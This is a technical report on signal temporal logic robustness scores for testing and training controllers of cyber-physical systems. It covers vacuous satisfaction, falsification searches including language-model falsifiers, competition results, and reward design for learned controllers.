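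Rodionova and colleagues distinguish between shifting all predicates in time together and shifting each one separately. Suppose two robots have to be at the same table at some moment within 40 seconds so that one can hand the other a part. The first is there from 10 to 20 seconds and the second from 18 to 30 seconds, so they overlap from 18 to 20 seconds. If both robots are late by the same amount, the handover still works with a delay of up to 22 seconds, which moves the start of the overlap to 40 seconds. This limit of 22 seconds is the synchronous time robustness. If only the second robot is late, it misses the first after a delay of more than 2 seconds, so the asynchronous time robustness, which allows separate delays, is 2 seconds.

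The researchers prove that the synchronous value is never smaller in magnitude than the asynchronous one. The synchronous value suits a test that starts late as a whole, while the asynchronous value suits systems whose parts can be late independently. The asynchronous value can be too conservative when one predicate becomes true before another stops being true. In one of the paper's examples, "p or q" holds for five steps in a row, but the asynchronous value at the first step is only 1. The overlapping driving modes made the ordinary score artificially low in a similar way.

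The sign of the time robustness means the same as the sign of the ordinary score, and zero is again inconclusive. But time robustness depends only on whether each predicate is true, so a margin of one millimetre counts the same as one of 10 metres. A car that keeps m one millimetre above zero for several minutes can have a large time robustness and an ordinary score close to zero. A tester who cares about deadlines therefore needs both scores.

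### Satisfied because nothing happened

Zhang and colleagues write that most requirements in industrial practice describe a trigger and a response, in the form "if A then B". Such a requirement holds whenever A is false, so a run can satisfy it without ever testing the response. This is called vacuous satisfaction, and the score alone does not reveal it.

Suppose that whenever the car ahead brakes at 4 metres per second squared (m/s²) or more, the car under test must brake at 2 m/s² or more within one second. The score at each moment is the larger of two numbers: how far the car ahead is from triggering the requirement, and how far the response exceeds its minimum. The score of the run is the smallest of these results. Now consider two tests:

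- In test 1 the car ahead never brakes harder than 3.9 m/s², and the car under test does not brake at all. At the hardest braking the two numbers are 0.1 and −2, so the run scores 0.1.
- In test 2 the car ahead suddenly brakes at 6 m/s². The car under test reaches 2.1 m/s² within a second and holds it until the car ahead stops braking. The two numbers are −2 and 0.1, so this run also scores 0.1.

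In test 1 the trigger almost happened, and the controller would have failed if it had. The score of 0.1 in that test measures the other car's behaviour. In test 2 the response was barely strong enough.

The score for a violation can be equally misleading. In *Interface-Aware Signal Temporal Logic*, Ferrère, Nickovic and colleagues describe a system that must answer each request with a grant within 2 time units. A request or a grant counts only if its signal reaches 4. In their trace, the request signal reaches 5, but the grant signal peaks at 1, which is 3 below the threshold. The score is still only −1, because lowering the request signal by 1 would remove the requests and leave nothing to answer.

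They fix this by declaring which quantities are inputs from the environment and which are outputs of the system, and then computing two separate numbers. For output robustness, a predicate on inputs alone counts as plus infinity if it is true and minus infinity if it is false, and only predicates that involve an output keep their margins. For input vacuity, predicates on inputs alone keep their margins and all others count as zero. In both cases, the values are then combined with the usual minima and maxima. The request example has an output robustness of −3, which is how far the grant signal fell short.

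In the braking tests, the deceleration of the car ahead is the input and that of the car under test is the output. Test 1 has an output robustness of infinity and an input vacuity of 0.1. No change in the response could have broken the requirement, and the car ahead was 0.1 m/s² from triggering it. Test 2 has an output robustness of 0.1 and an input vacuity of 0. Ferrère and colleagues give this key, where k is a positive number:

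| Output robustness | Input vacuity | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| plus infinity | k | satisfied whatever the outputs do |
| k | 0 | satisfied, and the outputs mattered |
| −k | 0 | violated, and the outputs mattered |
| minus infinity | −k | violated whatever the outputs do |

For a requirement of the form "always, if A then B", with A about inputs and B about outputs, the output robustness is the lowest score of B over the moments when A is true. Zhang and colleagues use the same idea in their search, scoring one part of an "or" only at the moments when the other part is false, so that they never take the maximum of the two parts' scores.

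Ferrère and colleagues tested their definitions on a simulated car engine. The engine controller was required to keep the air-to-fuel ratio within 0.147 (1%) of 14.7 for 2 seconds after the pedal angle jumped by more than 10 degrees. In one simulation, the pedal moved by 9.95 degrees and the ratio peaked at 14.767. The ordinary score was 0.08, the distance between that peak and the upper limit. But the pedal never triggered the requirement, so this score doesn't measure how well the controller did. Their definitions gave an infinite output robustness and an input vacuity of 0.05 degrees.

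The choice of units can make this worse. In another simulation, the pedal moved by 10.1 degrees, enough to trigger the requirement, and the ordinary score came from the air-fuel ratio. When the researchers expressed the pedal angle in revolutions instead of degrees, the score became 0.028, which is the 10-degree threshold divided by 360. This score came from moments when the pedal was at rest.

In a second case study, on the air supply of a hydrogen fuel cell, the trigger was a yes-or-no flag that the software stored as a number. Every passing run scored 0.5 and every failing run scored −0.5, so the ordinary score showed only whether a run passed. Output robustness showed how the margin varied with the controller's settings.

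The method depends on the trigger being an input. Take the earlier requirement that whenever m is down to 1 metre or less, it is back at 3 metres or more within two seconds. Since m depends on the controller, it is an output, and the formula contains no inputs. Suppose m falls to 1.3 metres and takes five seconds to return to 3. The trigger never happens, and the ordinary score is 0.3. The output robustness is also 0.3 and the input vacuity is 0, which according to the key means that the outputs mattered. They did, because a lower m could have triggered the requirement, but the run did not test the response.

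Ferrère and colleagues acknowledge such requirements and say their measure complements an older definition, under which a run is vacuous if the trigger never happens. A tester can apply that definition by counting how often A was true in the trace. If the count is zero, the run provides no direct evidence about the response.

### What to report with a score

These ambiguities are easier to spot if the tester knows which predicate and moment set the score. Ferrère and colleagues give a procedure for finding both. It works inward from the outermost operator of the formula, following the subformula or moment that supplied the minimum or maximum at each step. It ends at a predicate whose margin equals the score, apart from a possible change of sign, and returns every candidate if there is a tie. In the request example, it leads to the request signal for the ordinary score and the grant signal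 for the output robustness.

A score needs its unit and any scaling, because 2 km/h, 2 rpm and 2 times the measurement error are different margins. It also needs the exact formula, including the time intervals, since two formulas that are true for the same traces can give different scores. Records for three of the runs above could look like this:

| Run | Score | Formula | Scaling | Predicate and moment that set the score |
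|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise controller | 0.4 metres | always[0,50] (m ≥ 0) | none | m ≥ 0, at the third sample |
| Run B | 0.0006 (no unit) | always (speed < 120 km/h and engine speed < 4,750 rpm) | each margin divided by its limit | engine speed < 4,750 rpm, at the highest engine speed |
| Braking test 1 | 0.1 m/s² | always (if braking ahead ≥ 4 m/s² then eventually[0,1] (own braking ≥ 2 m/s²)) | none | braking ahead ≥ 4 m/s², when the car ahead braked hardest |

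In the last row, the trigger predicate set the score, and it was false at that moment. The 0.1 m/s² is therefore how far the trigger was from being true, not the strength of the response.

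## What the score adds to pass-fail testing

A pass-fail test can also account for margins if the tester makes the requirement stricter. In the cruise example, the recorded run still passes if the required gap grows by up to 0.4 metres, which equals the run's score.

### The score as a series of verdicts

The same relation holds for any formula once every "not" applies directly to a predicate. We can always rewrite a formula this way. "Not always A" means "eventually not A", "not (A and B)" means "not A, or not B", and "not (m ≤ 1)" means "m > 1". Rewriting changes neither the verdict nor the score, and the score can then be computed using only minima and maxima of predicate margins. If we tighten every predicate by the same number c, so that m ≥ 0 becomes m ≥ c and v ≤ 30 becomes v ≤ 30 − c, every margin falls by c. Lowering every entry of a list by c also lowers its minimum and maximum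 by c, so the score of the whole formula falls by exactly c.

The rewriting has to come first because tightening a condition inside a "not" makes the formula easier to satisfy, as when "not (m ≤ 1)" becomes "not (m ≤ 0.8)".

A run that scores 0.4 passes every uniform tightening below 0.4 and fails every one above it. At exactly 0.4 the new score is zero, so the verdict depends on the ordinary yes-or-no rules. Conversely, a tester who accepts only runs that score above 0.4 metres is applying a pass-fail test with a stricter requirement, that m stays above 0.4. With the score, nobody has to choose the stricter limit in advance, because one calculation gives the verdict for every c. A tester with only yes-or-no answers would have to check the trace again for each value.

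Tightening also makes the scores of "if A then B" requirements easier to interpret. A tightened requirement of this kind applies more often and is harder to meet when it does. Suppose that whenever m is 1 metre or less, it must be back at 3 metres or more within two seconds. Equivalently, m must always be above 1 or reach 3 within two seconds. The run where m fell to 1.3 metres and took five seconds to recover scored 0.3. If the requirement is tightened by 0.4, m must always be above 1.4 or reach 3.4 within two seconds. The run fails this version because the dip to 1.3 now triggers the two-second deadline, which the run misses.

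Tightening uses the same number c for every predicate, whatever its unit, and leaves the time limits in the formula unchanged. It therefore does not solve the problems of mixed units and narrowly met deadlines.

### What a plain verdict does better

A pass-fail verdict has no unit, so it is easy to compare across requirements. *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI* (Song, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested controllers for nine industrial systems, including a cruise control, a steam condenser and a rocket that has to land on a target. "Satisfied in 97 of 100 runs" means the same for all of them, but a score of 0.4 would be a distance for the car and a pressure for the condenser.

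Pass-fail verdicts also give a failure rate directly, which is the basis for claims about the probability of failure. Averaging scores over many runs can hide a failure, just as averaging margins can hide one within a single run.

Unlike a pass-fail verdict, the score can depend on how an engineer words the requirement. For example, it can change when a specification splits one permitted range into two overlapping modes.

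### Searching for a violation

The score is most useful to a tester who is looking for failures. Falsification turns the search for a failing run into the search for a low score. For the cruise controller it could work like this:

1. The tester describes a test by a short list of numbers, such as the acceleration of the car ahead at ten evenly spaced times, and sets a permitted range for each number.
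2. A program picks values for these numbers, at first often at random, and joins them into an input signal.
3. The simulator runs the closed loop with this input and records the trace.
4. A monitor computes the score of the trace.
5. If the score is below zero, the search ends and the input is a counterexample. Otherwise an optimiser compares the scores so far, proposes new values that it expects to score lower, and the process continues from step 3 until the budget of simulations runs out.

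*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* gives the example of a simulated car whose speed must not exceed 120 in the first 20 seconds. Seven numbers set the throttle over 50 seconds and three set the brake. With the first three throttle numbers at full, the other four at zero and no braking, the speed peaks at 119.6 within the 20 seconds, and the run scores 0.42. With all seven at full throttle, the speed reaches 120.2 and the run scores −0.21.

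A car that stands still throughout scores 120 on the same requirement. The drop from 120 to 0.42 indicates that more throttle brings the car closer to a violation, so an optimiser can search in that direction. If the optimiser receives only verdicts, both runs return "pass" and it has no basis for choosing between the inputs until it finds a violation by chance, which ends the search.

Without a direction to search in, the tester can only sample inputs. Waga (2020), in *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Robustness-Guided Black-Box Checking*, notes that uniform random testing covers varied inputs well but is bad at finding rare counterexamples in a small part of the input space. If one input in 10,000 leads to a violation, random testing needs 10,000 simulations on average to find one. Waga adds that a simulation of a self-driving car and its surroundings can run at roughly real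 time, so 10,000 tests of 50 seconds each would take almost six days on one machine.

### The same controller under four searches

Song and colleagues studied how well such searches work on learned controllers. Each of their nine systems came with a conventional controller, and they trained alternatives by reinforcement learning. They gave every controller 100 random input signals and checked five types of requirement. The most important type is the one they call hard safety. For the cruise control, it requires the gap to stay at or above the safe distance for 50 seconds, which is the running example in this report.

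At this stage, Song and colleagues rated the controllers without the robustness score. They measured the share of runs that met the hard safety requirement, the average and largest deviation from the desired value, the share of time the system spent in a steady state, and the share of disturbances from which it recovered in time. The last figure counts only disturbances that occurred, so a run without any does not raise it. They also checked that each system did something, because a car that never moves can easily meet a requirement to keep its distance.

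A run's score is closely related to its largest error. In the chemical reactor, the error must stay within 0.5, so the score of a run is 0.5 minus its largest error. The mean score over 100 runs is therefore 0.5 minus the mean of their largest errors.

For every system, at least one controller never broke the hard safety requirement in the 100 random runs. Song and colleagues concluded that random sampling was too weak a test and turned to falsification. They used two search methods from each of two tools. Nelder–Mead and CMA-ES came from Breach, and simulated annealing and SOAR from S-TaLiRo. Each method had 30 trials per controller, with a budget of 300 simulations per trial. These are the numbers of successful trials for two of the systems, with the learned controllers listed by training algorithm:

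| Controller | Nelder–Mead | CMA-ES | Simulated annealing | SOAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, conventional | 3 | 16 | 2 | 0 |
| Cruise control, DDPG | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cruise control, TD3 | 25 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Cruise control, SAC | 1 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Fuel control, conventional | 0 | 0 | 9 | 11 |
| Fuel control, DDPG | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fuel control, PPO | 30 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Fuel control, A2C | 30 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

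The fuel controllers had to keep the air-to-fuel ratio within 20% of a reference value for 30 seconds. Nelder–Mead found a violation by the PPO controller in all 30 trials, after about 7 simulations on average. CMA-ES found one in 10 trials, with an average of 29 simulations. Simulated annealing and SOAR never found one, although each could run up to 9,000 simulations over its 30 trials. On the conventional fuel controller, however, only simulated annealing and SOAR found violations.

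A tester who had used only simulated annealing on the PPO controller would have reported a lowest score above zero after thousands of simulations. That score would have been correct for those runs, but another method found a lower one in only a handful of runs. The lowest score a search finds can never be below the controller's worst possible score under the permitted inputs, and it may be much higher. It depends on the search as well as the controller, so it means little unless the tester also states the method, the budget and the permitted inputs.

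The table only partly supports Song and colleagues' conclusion that existing falsification tools are not effective enough on learned controllers. None of the four methods broke the DDPG fuel controller, but possibly no permitted input can, in which case the searches missed nothing. A failed search counts against a method only where another method succeeded, and this happened with conventional controllers too. The selection of controllers also does not quite match its description. According to the paper, the searches covered only controllers that had never violated hard safety in the random runs. Yet two learned parking controllers and the conventional condenser controller failed on the first simulation in every trial, so it is hard to see how they could have passed 100 random runs.

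### The 2026 competition

*ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) presents the results of a yearly competition between falsification tools. Eight tools took part in 2026. For each requirement, a tool had ten attempts with up to 1,500 simulations each. The teams ran their tools on their own machines and submitted the inputs they found, and an organiser checked as many of these as possible with a separate program. In one format the teams could choose the shape of the input signals within certain rules, while in the other the shape was fixed, usually as a series of constant segments.

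Most of the benchmark systems have conventional controllers, such as the gear selection of an automatic transmission or the collision avoidance of an F-16. Two have learned controllers. In one, a neural network keeps a magnet floating at a target height that changes over time. In the other, a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one time step to the next, controls a steam condenser. Five synthetic benchmarks also use trained models, but each model is the whole system under test, with no separate controller.

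The main requirement for the magnet is that whenever it is too far from its target, it must be back within the tolerance in two seconds and stay there for one second. The tolerance is 0.005 plus 3% of the target height, and a second version of the requirement allows 4%. The table gives the number of successful attempts out of ten, with the mean number of simulations in those attempts in brackets:

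| Tolerance and input format | Random sampling | ForeSee | ConBO-LS | GLLMPro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3%, free | 10 (39) | 10 (73) | 10 (367) | not entered |
| 3%, fixed | 10 (277) | 10 (127) | 10 (76) | 10 (158) |
| 4%, free | 0 | 9 (326) | 0 | not entered |
| 4%, fixed | 4 (358) | 5 (809) | 0 | 10 (170) |

ForeSee avoids comparing margins in different units by computing scores for only some parts of a formula. ConBO-LS fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to choose the next input. GLLMPro gets its inputs from a language model. The comparison is not entirely fair to ConBO-LS, which had to divide its 1,500 simulations among all the magnet requirements. The organisers' program also did not confirm the random-sampling results for the magnet.

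With a 3% tolerance and free inputs, random sampling found violations faster than ForeSee and ConBO-LS. About one simulation in 39 broke the requirement, and at that rate a search needs little guidance. With a 4% tolerance, violations were so rare that random sampling failed in all ten attempts, while ForeSee succeeded in nine. For a target height of 2, that change raised the tolerance only from 0.065 to 0.085. A small change in the limit can therefore greatly change the number of failures in random runs. If the testers had recorded scores for the random runs, they could have seen how many passed narrowly.

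The condenser's pressure must stay between 87 and 87.5 from second 30 to second 35. No tool in the 2026 results broke this requirement, but a tool called FReaK had broken it a year earlier in all ten attempts, with 45 simulations on average, according to the 2025 competition figures in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers*. The 2026 results alone therefore don't show that the controller is safe. FReaK, which did not enter in 2026, fits a linear model to the recorded behaviour of the system and calculates which input would give the lowest score on that model.

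Khandait and colleagues declare no winner, because no tool was clearly better than all the others and several teams did not attempt every requirement.

### Language models as searchers

*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* replaces the optimiser with a general-purpose language model. The prompt contains the formula, the names and ranges of the inputs, and the ten most recent tests, each with its score, some output values, and the moment that determined the score. The model returns one new input, the simulator runs it, and the result goes into the next prompt.

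The researchers tried this on 21 requirements from the 2025 competition, with ten attempts each. To save money, they stopped each attempt after 100 simulations, while the competing tools had 1,500. Their falsifier still ranked first on 14 requirements, including two ties. On six of them, it found a violation in the first simulation of every attempt.

In those six cases the score did not guide the search, because there was no earlier score to learn from. For the speed limit of 120, a language model can use the words "throttle" and "brake" to pick full throttle without braking as a promising test. GLLMPro also broke this requirement on the first simulation in all ten attempts at the 2026 competition, whereas random sampling never broke it in 1,500 simulations. The researchers measured the effect of the words with a smaller model. Given only numbered inputs, their ranges and the scores, it broke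 the speed limit in nine of ten attempts and needed 25 simulations on average. When it was also given the input names and the formula, it succeeded every time and needed 1.4 simulations on average.

Feedback from earlier runs mattered more for harder requirements. One limits the car's speed in the first four seconds, but only if the engine stays below 3,000 rpm for 30 seconds. To violate it, the car must reach a high speed early while its engine speed stays low. When the smaller model was given names and the formula, nine of its attempts succeeded, after 34 simulations on average. Adding output values from earlier runs raised the number of successes to ten and lowered the average to 15 simulations. Adding the moment that set the score lowered the average to 10. The tracing procedure of Ferrère and colleagues, which finds the predicate and moment behind a score, can therefore help direct a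 search as well as explain a result.

The falsifier did much worse on the learned controllers. It found a violation of the magnet's 3% requirement in only one of ten attempts, after 97 simulations, and never found one for the 4% requirement or the condenser's. The limit of 100 simulations explains only part of this, since random sampling needed 39 on average for the 3% requirement. The researchers suggest that the method works best when the names of inputs and outputs indicate cause and effect, as they do for a throttle and a speed. It is hard to tell from a target height how a network will make a magnet overshoot.

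The exception is a third magnet requirement, which describes in detail how the magnet should settle in the first three seconds. The falsifier broke it with its first simulation in every attempt. The smaller model did the same when given only numbered inputs and ranges, so this success doesn't show that the model understood the system. GLLMPro, with its larger budget and the fixed input format, broke the 4% requirement in all ten attempts, so the failures of one language-model falsifier don't show that all of them would fail.

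A method that models the magnet's motion did better still. *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* describes a falsifier that trains a neural network to predict how the closed loop moves, then converts the network into a short equation. An optimiser calculates the input with the lowest score under this equation, and the falsifier then runs the real system on that input. If the real run passes, the falsifier adds it to the training data and starts again.

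The optimiser needs to know how a small change in the input would change the score. The ordinary minimum is awkward for this, because it depends on one sample at a time. The falsifier therefore replaces the minimum of the margins a₁ to a_m with the smooth formula

−(1/k)·log(e^(−k·a₁) + … + e^(−k·a_m))

in which every margin has some influence. With the paper's setting of k = 2, the five samples of the cruise example give 0.37 instead of 0.4. The ordinary score still decides whether the real run is a counterexample.

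This falsifier found inputs that violated the 3% and 4% requirements in every attempt, within four rounds. It violated the third requirement in six of ten attempts. Each attempt was limited to 10 runs of the real system, although the method could shape its inputs more freely than the competition's fixed format allows. The inputs it found change the target height so rapidly that the magnet never has time to settle. In one example, the equation predicted a score of −2.13 and the real system scored −2.01.

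### Flat and misleading scores

Unless they find a violation by luck, all these searches rely on the score falling as the inputs get closer to one. The optimiser has scores only for the inputs it has already tried, and it uses them to search for inputs with lower scores, aiming for one below zero.

The search gets no direction where the score is flat. In the speed-limit example, the last two of the seven throttle values take effect only after the 20 seconds are over, so changing them does not change the score. The flat region is larger when a requirement concerns a quantity with only a few possible values. In four of the transmission requirements this quantity is the gear, and the score stays at fixed levels such as 0.5 while the throttle varies. The language-model falsifier failed on two of these requirements in all ten attempts, although FReaK had found violations of both in fewer than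 ten simulations on average. The score can also look flat because of the scale problem, when a margin with large numbers masks the one that is changing.

Sudden jumps in the score cause a different difficulty. In *Automated Testing with Temporal Logic Specifications for Robotic Controllers*, Innes and Ramamoorthy (2021) simulated a robot arm carrying a cube from one container to another and varied the cube's mass from 20 to 70 grams. Up to about 35 grams, the score hardly changed because the task was easy. From 60 grams, it was flat again because the arm could not lift the cube. In between, the score jumped up and down because the cube slipped from the gripper at different points of its path. Two cubes of almost the same mass could have very different scores, so testing one was little help in predicting the score of the other.

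A score can also lead the search away from a violation. Suppose a cruise controller's score falls as the car ahead brakes harder, until it reaches 0.4 metres. If the car brakes any harder, the controller switches to an emergency stop and the score rises again. Suppose also that the controller fails when the car ahead brakes gently several times in a row, but scores 5 metres or more when the car does so only once or twice. An optimiser that always moves towards lower scores will settle on the single hard braking that scores 0.4 metres and never try the series of gentle ones.

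To guard against this, the tester can start the search from many different inputs, use more than one method, and spend part of the budget on random sampling. The results for the PPO fuel controller and the magnet show that switching methods and sampling randomly can both help. Waga notes that the tester learns very little if every search still ends with a score above zero. His tool, FalCAuN, builds a simplified model of the system as it searches, and the tester can reuse that model for other requirements or examine it after a failed search.

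### Mapping the score over test conditions

Falsification stops at the first violation, though there may be others, and the low-scoring runs before it give incomplete information about the rest. Innes and Ramamoorthy instead try to predict the score for every test condition in a given range. They fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the score for each untested condition and estimates how uncertain that prediction is.

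The method begins with 50 tests spread evenly over the range, then chooses the rest one at a time. For each completed test, it checks how well the other completed tests would have predicted the result. It assumes that conditions near a badly predicted test will be badly predicted too. It runs the next test where a weighted sum of this expected error and the model's uncertainty is highest. The weight shifts towards the expected error when the last prediction was worse than expected, and towards the uncertainty, which favours unexplored conditions, when it was better.

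Numerical scores make such a map more informative than pass-fail verdicts would. If two neighbouring conditions score 0.3 and 0.1, the model can predict that a condition a little further on will fail, which it could not infer from two passes. This study uses Mehdipour and colleagues' averaged scores, however, so a score's sign gives the verdict but its size is not a guaranteed distance from a violation.

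In one experiment, a robot arm had to knock a puck across a table so that it came to rest within 0.1 of a target. The researchers treated the arm's controller, which was trained by reinforcement learning, as a black box. They lowered the table's sliding friction from 0.1 to 0.06, a change the controller had not been trained for, and varied the target's position. After 50 to 60 experiments, the method was as accurate as the same number of evenly spaced tests, and with more experiments it was more accurate. It did no better than even spacing on the cube, whose scores were jagged.

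The map for the puck predicted failures when the target was on the far side of the table, where the arm knocked the puck over the edge, as expected on a more slippery surface. For nearer targets the score was mostly positive, because the arm could nudge the puck back after an overshoot. But there was a separate patch of negative scores in one of the near corners, where the target was almost level with the puck in one direction and far from it in the other. There the arm hit the puck too hard and could not get behind it in time to correct the shot. A falsification search could have stopped at the far edge of the table and missed this second weakness.

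## What changes when the controller was trained on the score

A falsification search keeps the controller fixed and changes the test conditions to lower the score. Training can instead change the network's weights to raise the same score. A high score then partly reflects how well the training optimized it, so it is weaker evidence of good driving than the same score from a controller trained another way.

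### Turning a score into a training signal

In reinforcement learning, the controller receives a number called a reward after each action, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the total. The simplest way to use a robustness score is to give it as the only reward, at the end of the run. A cruise controller that sends ten commands per second sends 500 in a 50-second run and gets one score, such as 0.4, for all of them. The algorithm has to compare many runs to find out which commands let the car get so close.

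Rewards at every step give faster feedback, but if the reward is m itself, the total can be high despite a violation, just as the mean can. The cruise trace with −0.4 as its third sample totals 15.7, while a run that holds m at 1 metre totals only 5. A better reward is the change in the lowest m so far. For the original trace, the lowest m so far is 6.0, 3.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, so the rewards are 6.0, −2.9, −2.7, 0 and 0, which add up to the score, 0.4.

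*Video2STL* (Atasever, Azbijari and colleagues, 2026) combines two rewards for robot arms. The first, given at every step, is the score of some short formulas over the last few moments. The second is a one-time reward for reaching each new stage of the task, as described by a longer formula, so the robot gains nothing by repeating a stage. On four tasks, the robots succeeded at some point in 85.8% of runs, but 67.0% of runs ended in success. With the simulator's hand-written reward, the figures were 81.5% and 59.5%.

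Developers who have equations for the system can use gradients instead. They calculate how a small change in each weight would change the score, and adjust all the weights at once. Kapoor, Balakrishnan and Deshmukh (2020), in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, train a network to predict how the system moves rather than to control it. At every step, an optimiser tries many sequences of actions on this model, picks the one whose predicted run scores highest, and carries out its first action.

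### Rewards that depend on the past

Most reinforcement learning algorithms assume that the current state is enough to predict future rewards. A robustness score breaks this assumption. Suppose two runs are in the same state after 40 seconds, with m at 5 metres, but m earlier fell to 0.4 metres in one and to 4 metres in the other. If m stays at 5 metres in both from then on, the runs score 0.4 and 4. An algorithm that uses only the current state has to predict the same result for both, which can make learning unstable.

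For this requirement, adding the lowest m so far to the state is enough. Formulas with nested operators need more memory, because several deadlines can be open at once. Adding every past measurement always works, but it makes the network's input very large in long runs.

Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, keep only the information still needed to evaluate the formula. They translate the formula into an automaton, a set of stages with rules for moving between them, and give each open deadline a clock. For example, a formula might require that whenever m is 1 metre or less, it returns to 3 metres or more within two seconds. When m falls to 1 metre, the reward machine starts a clock. If m reaches 3 metres in time, the machine marks the deadline as met. Otherwise it enters a failure stage that it cannot leave. The controller receives the stages and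 clock readings along with the measurements, so the controller's current state again contains everything that determines the reward.

Some stages count as accepting, such as a stage with no open deadline in this example. The machine gives a reward r for each step spent entirely in accepting stages and discounts later rewards by a factor of 1 − r per step. With r = 0.1, a run that always gets the full reward has a total of 0.1 + 0.09 + 0.081 + … = 1. Bozkurt and colleagues prove that a controller with an expected total of exactly 1 satisfies the formula with probability 1. This condition is very strict because a step with an open deadline gets less than the full reward, so even a run that meets every deadline can total less than 1.

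The machine rewards larger margins, although it does not compute a robustness score. It treats each measurement as slightly uncertain, so a robot just inside its target region counts as partly outside. In the paper's worked example, a robot 0.1 inside the edge counts as 60% inside.

The researchers tested the method on five simulated systems, including a cart with a pole and several robot arms. The task required a position x to exceed 3 and later fall below −3, while always staying between −6 and 6. In a harder version, x also had to return to between −2 and 2 within 30 steps of each visit to a target. For comparison, they trained other controllers directly on the robustness score, using either 5, 50 or 500 past values of x or a network with its own memory.

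Without the deadline, the reward-machine controllers quickly learned to satisfy the formula in every test run. They did better than the controllers trained to maximise the robustness score in four of the five systems. With the deadline, the score-trained controllers did much worse, while the reward-machine controllers still passed all or nearly all runs. The reward-machine controllers also got higher robustness scores than the score-trained ones. Removing the treatment of uncertainty left the number of passing runs about the same but usually lowered their scores.

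The method has a limited memory. In the experiments, the machine could track 50 entries at a time, and it counts any further entry as a failure. A formula that opens many deadlines at once could therefore lower the reward of a controller that meets them all.

### Smooth minimums and maximums

Because a minimum depends on a single moment of the run, its gradient jumps when another moment becomes the worst. The log-sum-exp formula used in the magnet search avoids this by smoothing the minimum. The matching formula for the maximum of n margins is

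(1/k)·log(e^(k·a₁) + … + e^(k·aₙ))

where k sets the sharpness. If the largest margin is M, the sum is at least e^(k·M) and at most n times that. The result therefore lies between M and M + ln(n)/k. For 500 samples and k = 10, the error can be as large as 0.62.

Suppose a car must come within 1 metre per second of its set speed at least once during a run, but its speed error stays at 1.4 metres per second. All 500 margins are −0.4, so the exact score is −0.4. The smooth score is +0.22, which wrongly indicates a pass.

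The smooth minimum has the opposite error and is never above the exact minimum. A car that holds m at 0.4 metres for 500 samples passes "always m ≥ 0" but gets a smooth score of −0.22. Scoring too low is the safer error for a requirement with only "always" and "and". If the requirement also contains "eventually" or "or", the smooth score can be too high or too low.

A larger k reduces the error. To keep it below 0.05 with 500 samples, k has to be about 125. But the gradient then depends almost entirely on the worst moment, which was the original difficulty. With k = 2, the third sample of the cruise trace already accounts for 94% of the gradient. With k = 0.5, its share falls to 52%, but the smooth score is −0.89 even though the run passes.

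Some smooth scores always have the correct sign, and Atasever and colleagues use one for this reason. Another is the exponential score used in the BarrierNet experiments described below. For "always" and "and", if the smallest margin s is positive, it replaces each margin a with

s·(2 − e^((s − a)/s))

This value equals s for the smallest margin and approaches 2s for large ones. The score is a weighted mix of s and the average of these values, so it lies between s and 2s. A similar formula handles negative margins. With equal weights, the cruise trace scores 0.56, and it would score −0.24 if its third sample were −0.4. The score's sign is correct, but as with the averaged scores, its size is not a guaranteed margin.

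### Controllers with built-in conditions

In *Learning Robust and Correct Controllers from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications Using BarrierNet*, Liu, Xiao and Belta (2023) trained controllers for a simulated robot moving in two dimensions. The robot had to reach one region within 2 seconds and another between 2 and 5 seconds, while avoiding two obstacles. They trained a plain neural network on the exponential score, minus a small penalty for strong acceleration. They also trained BarrierNet, which adds a final layer that corrects each command to satisfy conditions derived from the formula. For example, to make the robot reach a region in time, a condition keeps it inside a circle that shrinks to the size of the region by the deadline.

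BarrierNet had a positive mean score from the start of training, whereas the plain network needed about 150 iterations to reach one. An untrained controller that used BarrierNet's conditions with random settings also satisfied the formula, but it only reached the edge of the second region, while both trained controllers reached its centre. Training therefore increased the margin by which BarrierNet satisfied the formula, but the conditions were enough to satisfy it without training.

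BarrierNet needs the system's equations, and its formulas cannot contain "or", "until" or nested operators. In this experiment, the robot could also accelerate as hard as it liked. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Feasibility-aware Learning of Robust Temporal Logic Controllers using BarrierNet*, added a limit on acceleration, which can make it impossible to obey all the conditions at once. They included this limit in the score and compared five controllers:

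| Controller | Score | Sample runs |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained conditions | negative | missed the second region |
| Plain network | below the BarrierNet versions at most iterations | several runs by this controller and the 2023 BarrierNet crossed an obstacle |
| BarrierNet as in 2023 | peak about 0.45 | see plain network |
| BarrierNet with conditions that adapt during the run | peak about 0.6, negative at some iterations | all passed |
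| The same, also trained to keep the conditions compatible | peak about 0.7, always positive | all passed |

Each trained controller's score is a mean over several runs, so the 2023 BarrierNet could score about 0.45 even though some of its runs hit an obstacle.

The researchers attribute the untrained controller's failure to the time between commands. The proof behind BarrierNet assumes that the controller corrects its commands continuously, but in the simulation it corrected them only every 0.1 seconds. The conditions can therefore fail between commands, even though the proof is correct for the idealised controller.

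### Repairing a controller without breaking it

Developers can also use the score to fix a controller that fails from some starting states, but changing the weights affects every starting state, including those that already work. Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023), in *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works*, divide the starting states into small regions and protect the regions where a verification tool can prove success. Their method makes random changes to the weights and favours changes that raise the scores of failing starting states. It rejects any change that gives a negative score to a sampled starting state in a protected region.

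They tried this on an underwater vehicle that had to stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipe for 30 seconds, and on a simulated car that had to get up a hill within 110 seconds. The table compares their method with the same kind of random search without protection:

| System and method | Failing regions repaired | Proven regions lost |
|---|---|---|
| Underwater vehicle, protected | 730 of 896 (81.4%) | 0 of 141 |
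| Underwater vehicle, unprotected | 730 of 896 (81.4%) | 9 of 141 |
| Hill car, protected | 123 of 523 (23.5%) | 0 of 366 |
| Hill car, unprotected | 189 of 523 (36.1%) | 29 of 366 |

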